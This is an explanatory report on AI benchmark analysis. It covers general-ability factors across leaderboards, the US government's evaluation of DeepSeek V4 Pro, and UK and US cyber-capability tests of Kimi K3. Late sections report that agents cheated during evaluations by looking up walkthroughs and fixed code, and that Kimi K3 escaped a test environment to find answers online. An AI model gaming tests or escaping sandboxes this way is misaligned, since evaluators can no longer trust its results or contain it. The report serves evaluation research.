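Within each year, models that are better at coding are always worse at science, and the correlation between the two scores is −1. But across all six models the correlation is +0.81, and the first principal component would account for 90% of the variance. An analyst who saw only the pooled scores would report a strong general ability. Subtracting each year's average from that year's scores would return the correlation to −1.

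A company deciding whether to replace model B with model E needs only the average. But buyers more often have to choose between models of the same age, such as D, E and F, and the average doesn't help them because all three have the same one, 80.

Real scores are less extreme than these. On the leaderboard, release date accounts for about half the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). Zhu fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date, kept only each configuration's distance above or below the line, and repeated the factor analysis. The first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. But the 95% interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 points, so the true fall could be very large or zero. When the analysis used one configuration per model, the fall was 24 points.

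A smaller analysis suggests that much of the general factor remains after removing the trend over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used 19 models with scores on the same five benchmarks. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. All ten correlations stayed positive. So, unlike in the invented table, models that score better on one benchmark than expected for their release date still tend to do so on the others.

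Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. This is plausible, but the earlier group had eight models and the later one only four. Correlations between benchmarks also tend to shrink when models are closer in ability, even if none has specialised.

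Later models are better, and adjusting for date removes that progress along with any coincidence of timing. The adjustment also can't show whether developers have been improving one underlying ability or many separate ones in parallel, since scores would rise over time in either case.

After the adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor, so Zhu reports that the economic benchmarks do not form a factor of their own. In the three-factor fit, though, all four loaded most heavily on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. But AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, loaded on that factor at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so "economic" would be a doubtful name for it.

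### Predicting a missing column

Zhu then took a different approach to testing whether the economic benchmarks reflect only general ability. If they do, a model's average score on the other benchmarks should predict its economic scores as well as anything more detailed could.

To predict GDPval from the other benchmarks, Zhu removed its column and summarised the remaining eleven scores in two ways, as a plain average and as positions on three factors. Zhu then fitted a regression of GDPval on each summary using four fifths of the configurations, and used it to predict the GDPval scores of the remaining fifth. Zhu repeated this until every configuration had a prediction from a regression fitted without its scores, and did the same for the other three economic benchmarks. The factors had to be re-estimated each time, because the configurations being tested would otherwise have influenced them.

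The plain average explained 77% of the variance in the economic scores. Three factors raised this to 81%. The gain is small, but its 95% interval excludes zero for the four benchmarks together and for each of them except τ²-Bench. (Oddly, the first of the three factors explained only 11% by itself, so the plain average is the better stand-in for general ability here.)

The gain was at least as large on the eight other benchmarks, so it isn't evidence of anything special about paid work. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors when predicting the fourth. Withholding all four at once would show whether academic tests alone can predict performance on work-like tasks, but Zhu did not do this.

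The gain also depends on the statistical method. These figures come from ridge regression, which gives each predictor a weight and adds up the results. Tree-based learners sort cases by a series of thresholds, such as whether a model's average is above a certain value. With both tree-based learners Zhu tried, the three factors predicted much worse than the plain average. But these learners were also less accurate than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 configurations are few for such methods, so their failure may have more to do with the small sample than with the benchmarks. The plan had not specified which method would decide the matter. Zhu reasonably chose ridge regression because its errors were lowest, but did so only after seeing the results.

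### How both results can be right

Parallel analysis found only one factor, yet several factors predicted better than a single average. These results are compatible because a second factor can be too small for parallel analysis to count and still make predictions a little more accurate. To be counted, it had to capture more variance than one and a half benchmarks contribute. The second factor in the actual data captured slightly less than one benchmark's worth.

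Body measurements work in a similar way. Tall people have longer arms, longer legs and bigger feet, so a single factor for body size would account for most of the differences between people's measurements. Differences in leg length relative to the trunk might be too small to count as a second factor, but knowing them would still help a tailor make trousers that fit better.

The number of models also matters. Chance patterns are stronger in small samples, so parallel analysis with 96 configurations sets a high threshold for keeping a factor. A prediction test can detect a small improvement in the same sample because it compares two predictions for the same configuration, and whatever makes that configuration hard to predict affects both. Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and state which one a claim of validity depends on.

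Both tests use only data from the leaderboard, so a benchmark could pass both and still be a poor guide to how well a model does a real job.

### One factor, three, five or eight

Other researchers have counted different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). Ilić and Gignac found one general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023). Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found eight (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025), and Kearns kept five (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2025).

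| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Factors | How the researchers chose the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 | A balance of fit and simplicity |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1, plus a weaker one | Parallel analysis, then changes to improve the fit |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of the variance in total |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis |
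| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 1 | Parallel analysis |

Part of the difference comes from the rules for choosing how many factors to keep. An eigenvalue of 1 is one benchmark's worth of variance, or 2.3% of the total with 44 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues therefore use a low threshold, and they do not claim that eight is the correct number of factors. On Zhu's own data, a criterion that gives more weight to improvements in fit would have selected four factors instead of one. Sample size matters too. With thousands of models, chance patterns are weak, so parallel analysis keeps smaller factors.

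The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. A factor can appear only if several benchmarks share it. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, though with only 29 models, the three-factor solution fitted the scores rather poorly. One factor was "language modelling", whose tasks included direct measures of how well a model predicts the next word. Artificial Analysis's twelve benchmarks include no such task, so that factor could not have appeared there. Ilić and Gignac used mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. Their general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people, and they suspect that the similarity of the tests inflated this figure.

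Kearns suspects that the general factor mostly reflects model size. Models with more parameters do better at almost everything, as do newer models. When Kearns adjusted each score for model size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size therefore explains some of the correlation, but most of it remains.

Kearns also reports a larger change. The first factor held 72% of the common variance in an ordinary factor analysis, but in a new model that accounts for size, the largest factor held 41% and the next 36%. The new model also converts the scores to a log-odds scale. Kearns found almost the same split, 41% and 37%, with the conversion alone, so the conversion rather than size broke up the dominant factor. On Zhu's data, a similar conversion had the opposite effect and raised the first factor's share to 92%.

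Zhu at first misread that change as an effect of size and used it to predict that adjusting for release date would produce a fall of at least 15 points. The actual fall was 14.9 points, so Zhu counts the prediction as failed. The near miss means very little, because the threshold came from a misreading and the interval is wide. Zhu adjusted for date rather than size because developers of frontier models mostly don't publish parameter counts.

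### Equal totals, opposite strengths

The counts come from whole populations of models, but two individual models can differ much more than a dominant general factor might suggest. In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models in simulated rooms described in text, where an agent has to work out requirements that its instructions don't state. For example, an agent told to move the heaviest cup has to compare weights, and one told to move a dining table has to notice that the table is too heavy to carry alone and find a partner.

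GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had similar averages over seven kinds of task, 74.7% and 73.9%. But GPT-4o scored much higher on comparing the properties of objects (77.8% to 41.9%), and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on tasks that needed both tools and teamwork (48.5% to 32.0%). Two newer models from one company, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, differed in the same way but by less. They averaged 80.1% and 79.5%, but Sonnet led by 14 points on comparing objects and Opus led by 5 on using tools.

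Across twelve of the stronger models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between comparing objects and either using tools or noticing the need for a partner. The sample is small, and the models were closer in ability than those in most of the factor studies, which tends to lower correlations. But a buyer also chooses among a few models of similar ability, so this result is more relevant to that choice than a correlation across six years of models.

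A general factor also covers only the kinds of task that went into it. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a general factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models, then gave ten leading models tests that psychologists use on people. In one of these, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when it also had a written description, which contained no new information. People scored about 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves, as the models could.

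In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first overall and GPT-6.2 Astra second, and noted that Astra was strong in science. The science scores are a better guide than the overall ranking for a laboratory choosing between the two, and a trial on the laboratory's own problems would be even better.

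## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro: how the choice of tasks changes the gap

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of its open-weight model V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. A week later CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published an evaluation of it. By CAISI's reading, DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. (The scores describe only the preview. SemiAnalysis dates the final version to 13 August.)

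### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 22 benchmarks. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on eight of the 21 benchmarks for which the report gives both scores, and several of its losses were narrow. It scored 80.6% to Opus's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, and 90.1% to Opus's 91.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

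In its own summary, DeepSeek claimed slightly less than "level", putting V4 Pro three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. It also did not compare V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released the day before V4 Pro. GPT-5.5 is the strongest model in CAISI's table, so the widest gaps there are with a model DeepSeek never claimed to match. Opus 4.6 is the better reference for comparing the two reports because it appears in both.

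### How CAISI set up its test

CAISI tested the models on nine benchmarks in five fields. It says it committed to these benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. Five of the nine were also in its 2025 evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, which gives this claim some support.

Two of the benchmarks are held-out. The first is PortBench, which CAISI built. An agent has to rewrite a command-line tool (a program run by typing commands) in a different programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. The second is the "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2, which consists of abstract puzzles that a few outside parties may have seen.

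For agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold and token budget, which limited how much text the model could read and write. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for mistakes, CAISI repeated GPQA Diamond, and V4 Pro scored 90%, matching DeepSeek's figure.

That check rules out a badly broken installation. But GPQA consists of questions and answers, so it can't show whether the scaffold suited V4 Pro. CAISI measured 74% for V4 Pro and 79% for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified, the only agent benchmark in both reports. V4 Pro's score was almost seven points lower than in DeepSeek's report, while Opus's was only about two points lower. DeepSeek had used its own software and allowed up to 500 steps. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers' and suggests prompts, scaffolds and budgets as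 the cause. The set-up probably accounts for part of the disagreement, though some of the seven points may be chance, since the standard error of V4 Pro's score was 2.8 points.

### The scores by field

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
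| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |

On all three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scores within three points of GPT-5.5 and higher than Opus 4.6. But it trails GPT-5.5 by 39 points on the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, 34 points on PortBench and 33 points on ARC-AGI-2.

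The PortBench gap is too wide to be luck, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives standard errors of 2.6 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.4 for V4 Pro. The hacking score is less certain because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 challenges and used a statistical model to estimate its score on the full set.

A tester who chose benchmarks after seeing these scores could have reported almost any gap. The averages below come from the table above.

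| Benchmarks counted | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 91.8% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| All nine, each benchmark counting equally | 86.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% |
| All nine, each field counting equally | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| Only hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 | 76.0% | 56.3% | 40.7% |

On six of the nine benchmarks, CAISI's scores support DeepSeek's conclusion that V4 Pro is about as good as Opus 4.6. V4 Pro is 16 points behind on the other three, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report.

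The gap also depends on how the tests are weighted. CAISI counts each field equally, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as ARC-AGI-2 alone. This widens the gap with GPT-5.5 from 14 points to 20. The rule is sensible because otherwise anyone could raise a model's result by adding more tests of what it is good at. But it also makes ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles a fifth of the total, and few users need a model for those. A company that wants a model for rewriting old software would learn more from the PortBench row than from any of the averages.

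### What 460 points mean

CAISI's headline result is not an average of percentages. It comes from a latent ability model like the one behind the Epoch index, except that every task has the same slope. CAISI puts the results on the scale that chess players use for ratings, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800, so the difference in odds is

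10^((1260 − 800)/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore have 14 to 1 odds of success, or about a 93% chance. Each rating has a margin of error of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which would make GPT-5.5's odds of success 11 to 18 times V4 Pro's.

Opus 4.6 scored 999, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times V4 Pro's. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap American model, scored 749 with a margin of error of 46, too close to V4 Pro's score to say which model is better.

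Except for the exam on which GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, every benchmark in the table shows less than a sixfold difference in odds, well below the fourteenfold figure. Part of the reason is that the fourteenfold figure applies to single tasks, and averaging over easy and hard tasks shrinks the difference. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time, GPT-5.5, with fourteenfold odds, would solve them 98% and 43% of the time. V4 Pro would then average about 43% and GPT-5.5 about 70%, which is only about a threefold difference in odds.

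A single rating also assumes that a model has the same advantage in every field, but the table shows the two models level on PUMaC and far apart on hacking. The 93% is a prediction for CAISI's mixture of tasks and could be quite inaccurate for a particular job.

The margins of error don't cover the choice of benchmarks either. CAISI fitted its model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, including older ones. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard methods for fitting such models come from human testing, which has many more test-takers and far fewer questions. AI models also tend to form clusters of similar ability, which those methods may not account for.

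### How saturation hides a gap

The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) calls a benchmark "saturated" when all or most models have effectively solved it. CAISI's formula shows how much of the gap between two models saturation can hide. Here the stronger model's odds of solving a task are always fourteen times the weaker model's, and only the task's difficulty changes.

| Weaker model's success rate | Stronger model's success rate | Gap in points |
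|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 21% | 79% | 58 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 96% | 99.7% | 4 |

The same difference in ability can therefore appear as a gap of 58 points or 4, depending on the tasks. Very hard tasks also hide the difference, because both models fail nearly all of them. A tester could make the gap look large by choosing tasks of medium difficulty, or make it nearly disappear by choosing old exams.

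CAISI's three mathematics tests use 143 high-school competition problems in all, and every model in the table scored at least 90% on each test, so the near-tie is weak evidence that the models are equally good at mathematics. DeepSeek's own report has better evidence from Apex, a much harder set of problems, on which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61%, GPT-5.4 54%, V4 Pro 38% and Opus 4.6 35%. V4 Pro's lead over Opus in mathematics may therefore well be real.

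Saturation also means that fields with equal weights can affect the rating unequally. In CAISI's model, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.04 when p is 96%. Mathematics therefore has much less influence on V4 Pro's rating than abstract reasoning, although their nominal weights are the same. The rating depends mostly on the fields where V4 Pro is well below a perfect score, which are also where it does worst against its rivals.

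### Contamination and held-out tasks

Contamination, where benchmark tasks or answers leak into training data, can hide a gap between models. Suppose a model can solve half of a benchmark's tasks and has also memorised the answers to a random 40% of them. It scores 70%, with 40% from memory and 30% from solving half of the remaining tasks. This is the same score as a model that can solve 70% of the tasks without memorised answers. Contamination can also create a gap between two equally able models if only one was trained on the answers.

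Agents can also find answers during a test. In its own evaluations, CAISI caught agents reading online walkthroughs of hacking challenges and looking up newer versions of the code in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's tasks are based on real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the newer code contains the solutions.

Held-out benchmarks prevent most contamination, so V4 Pro's weak results on both of CAISI's held-out benchmarks suggest that contamination may have raised its scores on public ones. DeepSeek could also have raised those scores by tuning the model for the kinds of task in public benchmarks, without training on the answers.

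But the table gives a reason to doubt that memorised answers inflated V4 Pro's public score. From SWE-bench Verified to PortBench, V4 Pro's score drops by 30 points, GPT-5.4 mini's by 32, Opus 4.6's by 19 and GPT-5.5's by 3. If V4 Pro's public score were inflated, it should have dropped further than a rival with the same public score and clean training data, but it dropped slightly less than GPT-5.4 mini. Either both models have inflated public scores, or PortBench is harder and exposes a weakness that SWE-bench Verified misses. The second explanation fits the scores just as well and assumes less misconduct.

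The hacking challenges fit the contamination explanation poorly. CAISI describes CTF-Archive as a public benchmark, yet it shows the widest gap of the nine benchmarks. If contamination affected those results, it may have helped the American models.

### The case against CAISI's test

CAISI is a US government body comparing American models with Chinese ones, and outsiders can't run PortBench. When NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, announced the 2025 results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the Secretary of Commerce said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". An evaluator in CAISI's position could bias a test without meaning to, for example by noticing and fixing more of the technical faults that hurt American models.

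Avoiding contamination is a good reason to keep the tasks private, but not to withhold a full description of the benchmark. CAISI had promised one but had not published it when it released the results. There is some evidence against a simple national bias. On PortBench, the American GPT-5.4 mini scored three points below V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6, also American, scored 18 points below GPT-5.5. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was the cheaper model, which a biased tester would be unlikely to want to find.

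CAISI's cost comparison is narrow. It includes only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, which leaves out money spent on failures. It also omitted both held-out benchmarks, PortBench because its cost method can't handle partial scores and ARC-AGI-2 because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. A customer who accepts DeepSeek's claim would want a comparison with Opus 4.6, which the price filter excluded.

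### A gap of a few per cent

Critics of the eight-month figure can also point to public leaderboards. According to The Next Web (2026), Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October.

The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026, before V4 Pro came out, Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, had 1,464. The difference of 39 points is 2.7% of the lower rating. But as with the Epoch index, only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink the gap to 1.6% without changing any prediction of how people would vote.

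Arena's ratings use the same scale as chess ratings, so a 39-point gap means that voters should prefer Opus 4.6's answer about 56% of the time. Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 GPT-4 had over 1,300 points and the best Chinese model under 1,000, which means that voters should have preferred GPT-4's answer at least 85% of the time. The gap in voters' preferences has therefore narrowed a great deal. But a voter comparing two answers is unlikely to find out whether a rewritten program passes its hidden tests.

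Estimates in months are easier to understand, but they also vary. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's index and finds V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was released in February 2026. But Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's strongest model. On Epoch AI's index it scores 152.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Matching V4 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro instead would make the lag about five months.

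Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its index. It compares this to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those two more than eight months apart. Progress comes in jumps, so points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, criticizes such indices more broadly for combining too many weaknesses and error bars into one number.

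### CAISI's later comparisons

In July 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of roughly six months. GLM-5.2 showed the same pattern as V4 Pro, scoring 75% on SWE-bench Verified and between 95% and 99% on the mathematics tests, but 42% on PortBench.

The two lags are not strictly comparable because the July results cover only four fields and omit ARC-AGI-2. The July mathematics scores also depended on the prompt. CAISI used one that Z.ai recommends for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 on any of those tests.

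UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared later that month. It covers only cybersecurity, so it isn't enough to determine overall capability.

### What a fair test would look like

The dispute is partly about whether public benchmarks overstate V4 Pro's ability. An evaluator accepted by both sides could test this by writing new tasks of the same kind as an old public set, such as fixing bugs that programmers repaired only after the models' training ended. Each model would then attempt both sets. The new tasks might be harder, so the evaluator would compare how far each model's score fell. If V4 Pro fell from 74% to 60% and Opus 4.6 from 79% to 74%, V4 Pro would have fallen 9 points further (14 − 5), which would be evidence of contamination or of tuning for public tests.

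Such a test would need many tasks. With 200 old and 200 new tasks, scores near 75%, and independent results, the extra fall would have a margin of error of about 12 points. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 1,150 tasks of each kind, more than twice the 489 in CAISI's version of SWE-bench Verified. Running both models on the same tasks would reduce the margin somewhat.

The evaluator should also run each model twice, once in a common scaffold and once in the one its developer prefers. If V4 Pro caught up with Opus 4.6 when run in DeepSeek's preferred scaffold, the original gap would have come largely from the choice of scaffold. To show that it did not choose tasks based on their results, the evaluator could publish the task weights and a digital fingerprint of the task files before the test, then release the tasks afterwards. Anyone could then check that the tasks had not changed,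 and DeepSeek could look for unfair ones. However, the tasks would no longer be held-out, so testing the next model would require new ones.

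## The cyber tests of Kimi K3: how time, tools and training set the measured limit

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published a joint assessment of how well the model could carry out cyberattacks. They could run only a few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they call the results preliminary.

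### What the two tests measure

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets toward turning a known software flaw into a working attack, or exploit. Its 41 tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model earns partial credit for reaching the stages before the final one, which is full control, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

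The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

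| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks ending in full control, out of 41 | 20 on average | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

If ExploitBench had counted only full control, the US models would have scored 49%, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would have tied at zero. ExploitBench also gives partial credit, which shows that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2.

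Kimi K3 completed the whole network in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have ended at about step 15 on average. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had ensured there was a route to the end. These conditions make the result weak evidence about whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

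The institutes also tested the US models with their system-level safeguards turned off, although these are on in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what an ordinary attacker could get from Kimi K3 and from the US models is therefore probably smaller than the gap in the table.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale of overall cyber ability, but had to rely on ExploitBench alone. All of ExploitBench's tasks involve one piece of software, V8, so a model that was bad only at attacking V8 would look bad at hacking in general. This makes Kimi K3's margin of error on the scale wider than the other models'.

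### Why the result is a floor

One complete run proves that Kimi K3 can get through the network. The model might also have finished the nine incomplete runs with more tokens, a better scaffold or different prompts, so its test score shows only the minimum it can do.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published the same month, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" the maximum ability of open-weight models, because it did not tune the set-up to improve their performance. A real attacker could spend months adapting tools to a single model. AISI planned to test Kimi K3 on the same basis as the other two models.

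A model's test successes set a lower bound on its capability only if it achieved them without cheating. In July, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. Testers therefore need to check how a model succeeded before they count the success.

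### Scores that rise with the budget and scores that level off

Limits on tokens keep tests affordable, and for a long time they had little effect on the results. The AI Security Institute wrote in March 2026 that many earlier models soon stopped improving when given more tokens, because they lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long tasks.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models with different token budgets on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent with larger budgets and that newer models gained the most. A fixed token limit therefore hides more of a newer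 model's ability than an older one's, which makes progress look slower than it is.

The invented scores below show why one budget is not enough.

| Token limit per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 40% |
| 10 million | 35% | 49% |
| 100 million | 50% | 50% |

At 100 million tokens, both models score 50%. Model B gained only one point from the last tenfold increase in tokens, so it is probably close to its limit with these tools. Model A gained 15 points from each tenfold increase, so its score mostly reflects the testers' token limit. It might reach 65% at a billion tokens, but only a test could confirm that. If the testers had stopped at 10 million tokens, Model B would have led by 14 points.

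AISI plots this kind of curve for the simulated network. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. If AISI had stopped both models at step 11, they would have looked equally good.

Because GLM-5.2's curve had levelled off, step 11 is a fairly good estimate of how far it usually gets with that scaffold. The curve doesn't show why it stopped, but AISI suggests that GLM-5.2 may lack the hacking skill for a particular step or may be unable to keep a long task going. A tester could check by starting the model just beyond the step where it stalled. If it then made quick progress, a missing skill would be the more likely cause. If it soon stalled again, the length of the task might be the problem, and a scaffold that kept better notes might help. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, but no step can be an absolute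 barrier for it, because one run passed all 32.

Equal token budgets also cost different amounts. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI puts a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone with $85 could buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro. The extra runs would help if V4 Pro sometimes got much further than its average, but not if every run stalled at the same point.

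A larger token budget doesn't always change how models compare, though. On a separate set of short hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, AISI found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the four-months-older Opus 4.6, and V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then used a larger set of tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed model.

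### Training a model to do its worst

Prompts, scaffolds and budgets bring out abilities a model already has, while further training can give it new ones. Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so its developer needs to know how dangerous that training could make it.

Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested how capable it could make them in biology and cybersecurity through extra training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. For biology, the model practised on tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. For cybersecurity, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges.

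The specially trained versions still did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below "High", the level of dangerous capability at which its rules call for stronger precautions. gpt-oss may have slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

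The score of a specially trained model is also a lower bound, because someone might train it better. Treating it as an estimate of an upper bound assumes that attackers won't do better than OpenAI did. That assumption was reasonable in 2025, since few attackers could match OpenAI's staff, computers and training software. It becomes less reasonable over time, because training methods improve and the downloaded weights remain available. An inability argument also requires tests that resemble the real danger, since a model could do poorly at capture-the-flag and still be useful for another part of an attack.

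Kimi K3 shows how far further training can move the limit. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a general model into a useful assistant or agent. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without holding back hacking material solved 90.5%. (Moonshot's test is not ExploitBench, and Kimi K3's similar scores on the two are a coincidence.)

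The July tests of Kimi K3 were therefore a poor guide to how capable further training could make it by October. Most attackers could not afford this much training for a model of nearly three trillion parameters, but a government or a large company might be able to.

### Removing hacking from the training data

Moonshot did not release the version that scored 90.5%. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rising steadily with more post-training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the mid-training data, which a model learns from between its first general training and its final tuning, and to security tasks among the reinforcement learning exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

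It then compared the versions on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A model had three attempts to take full control of each target. The released version solved 81%, while DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

The model's reinforcement learning included security tasks, so Maier is too generous when he writes that nobody had deliberately trained it to hack. He is right that the comparison is useful and unusual, since few developers train a model with and without a dangerous subject and then publish both scores.

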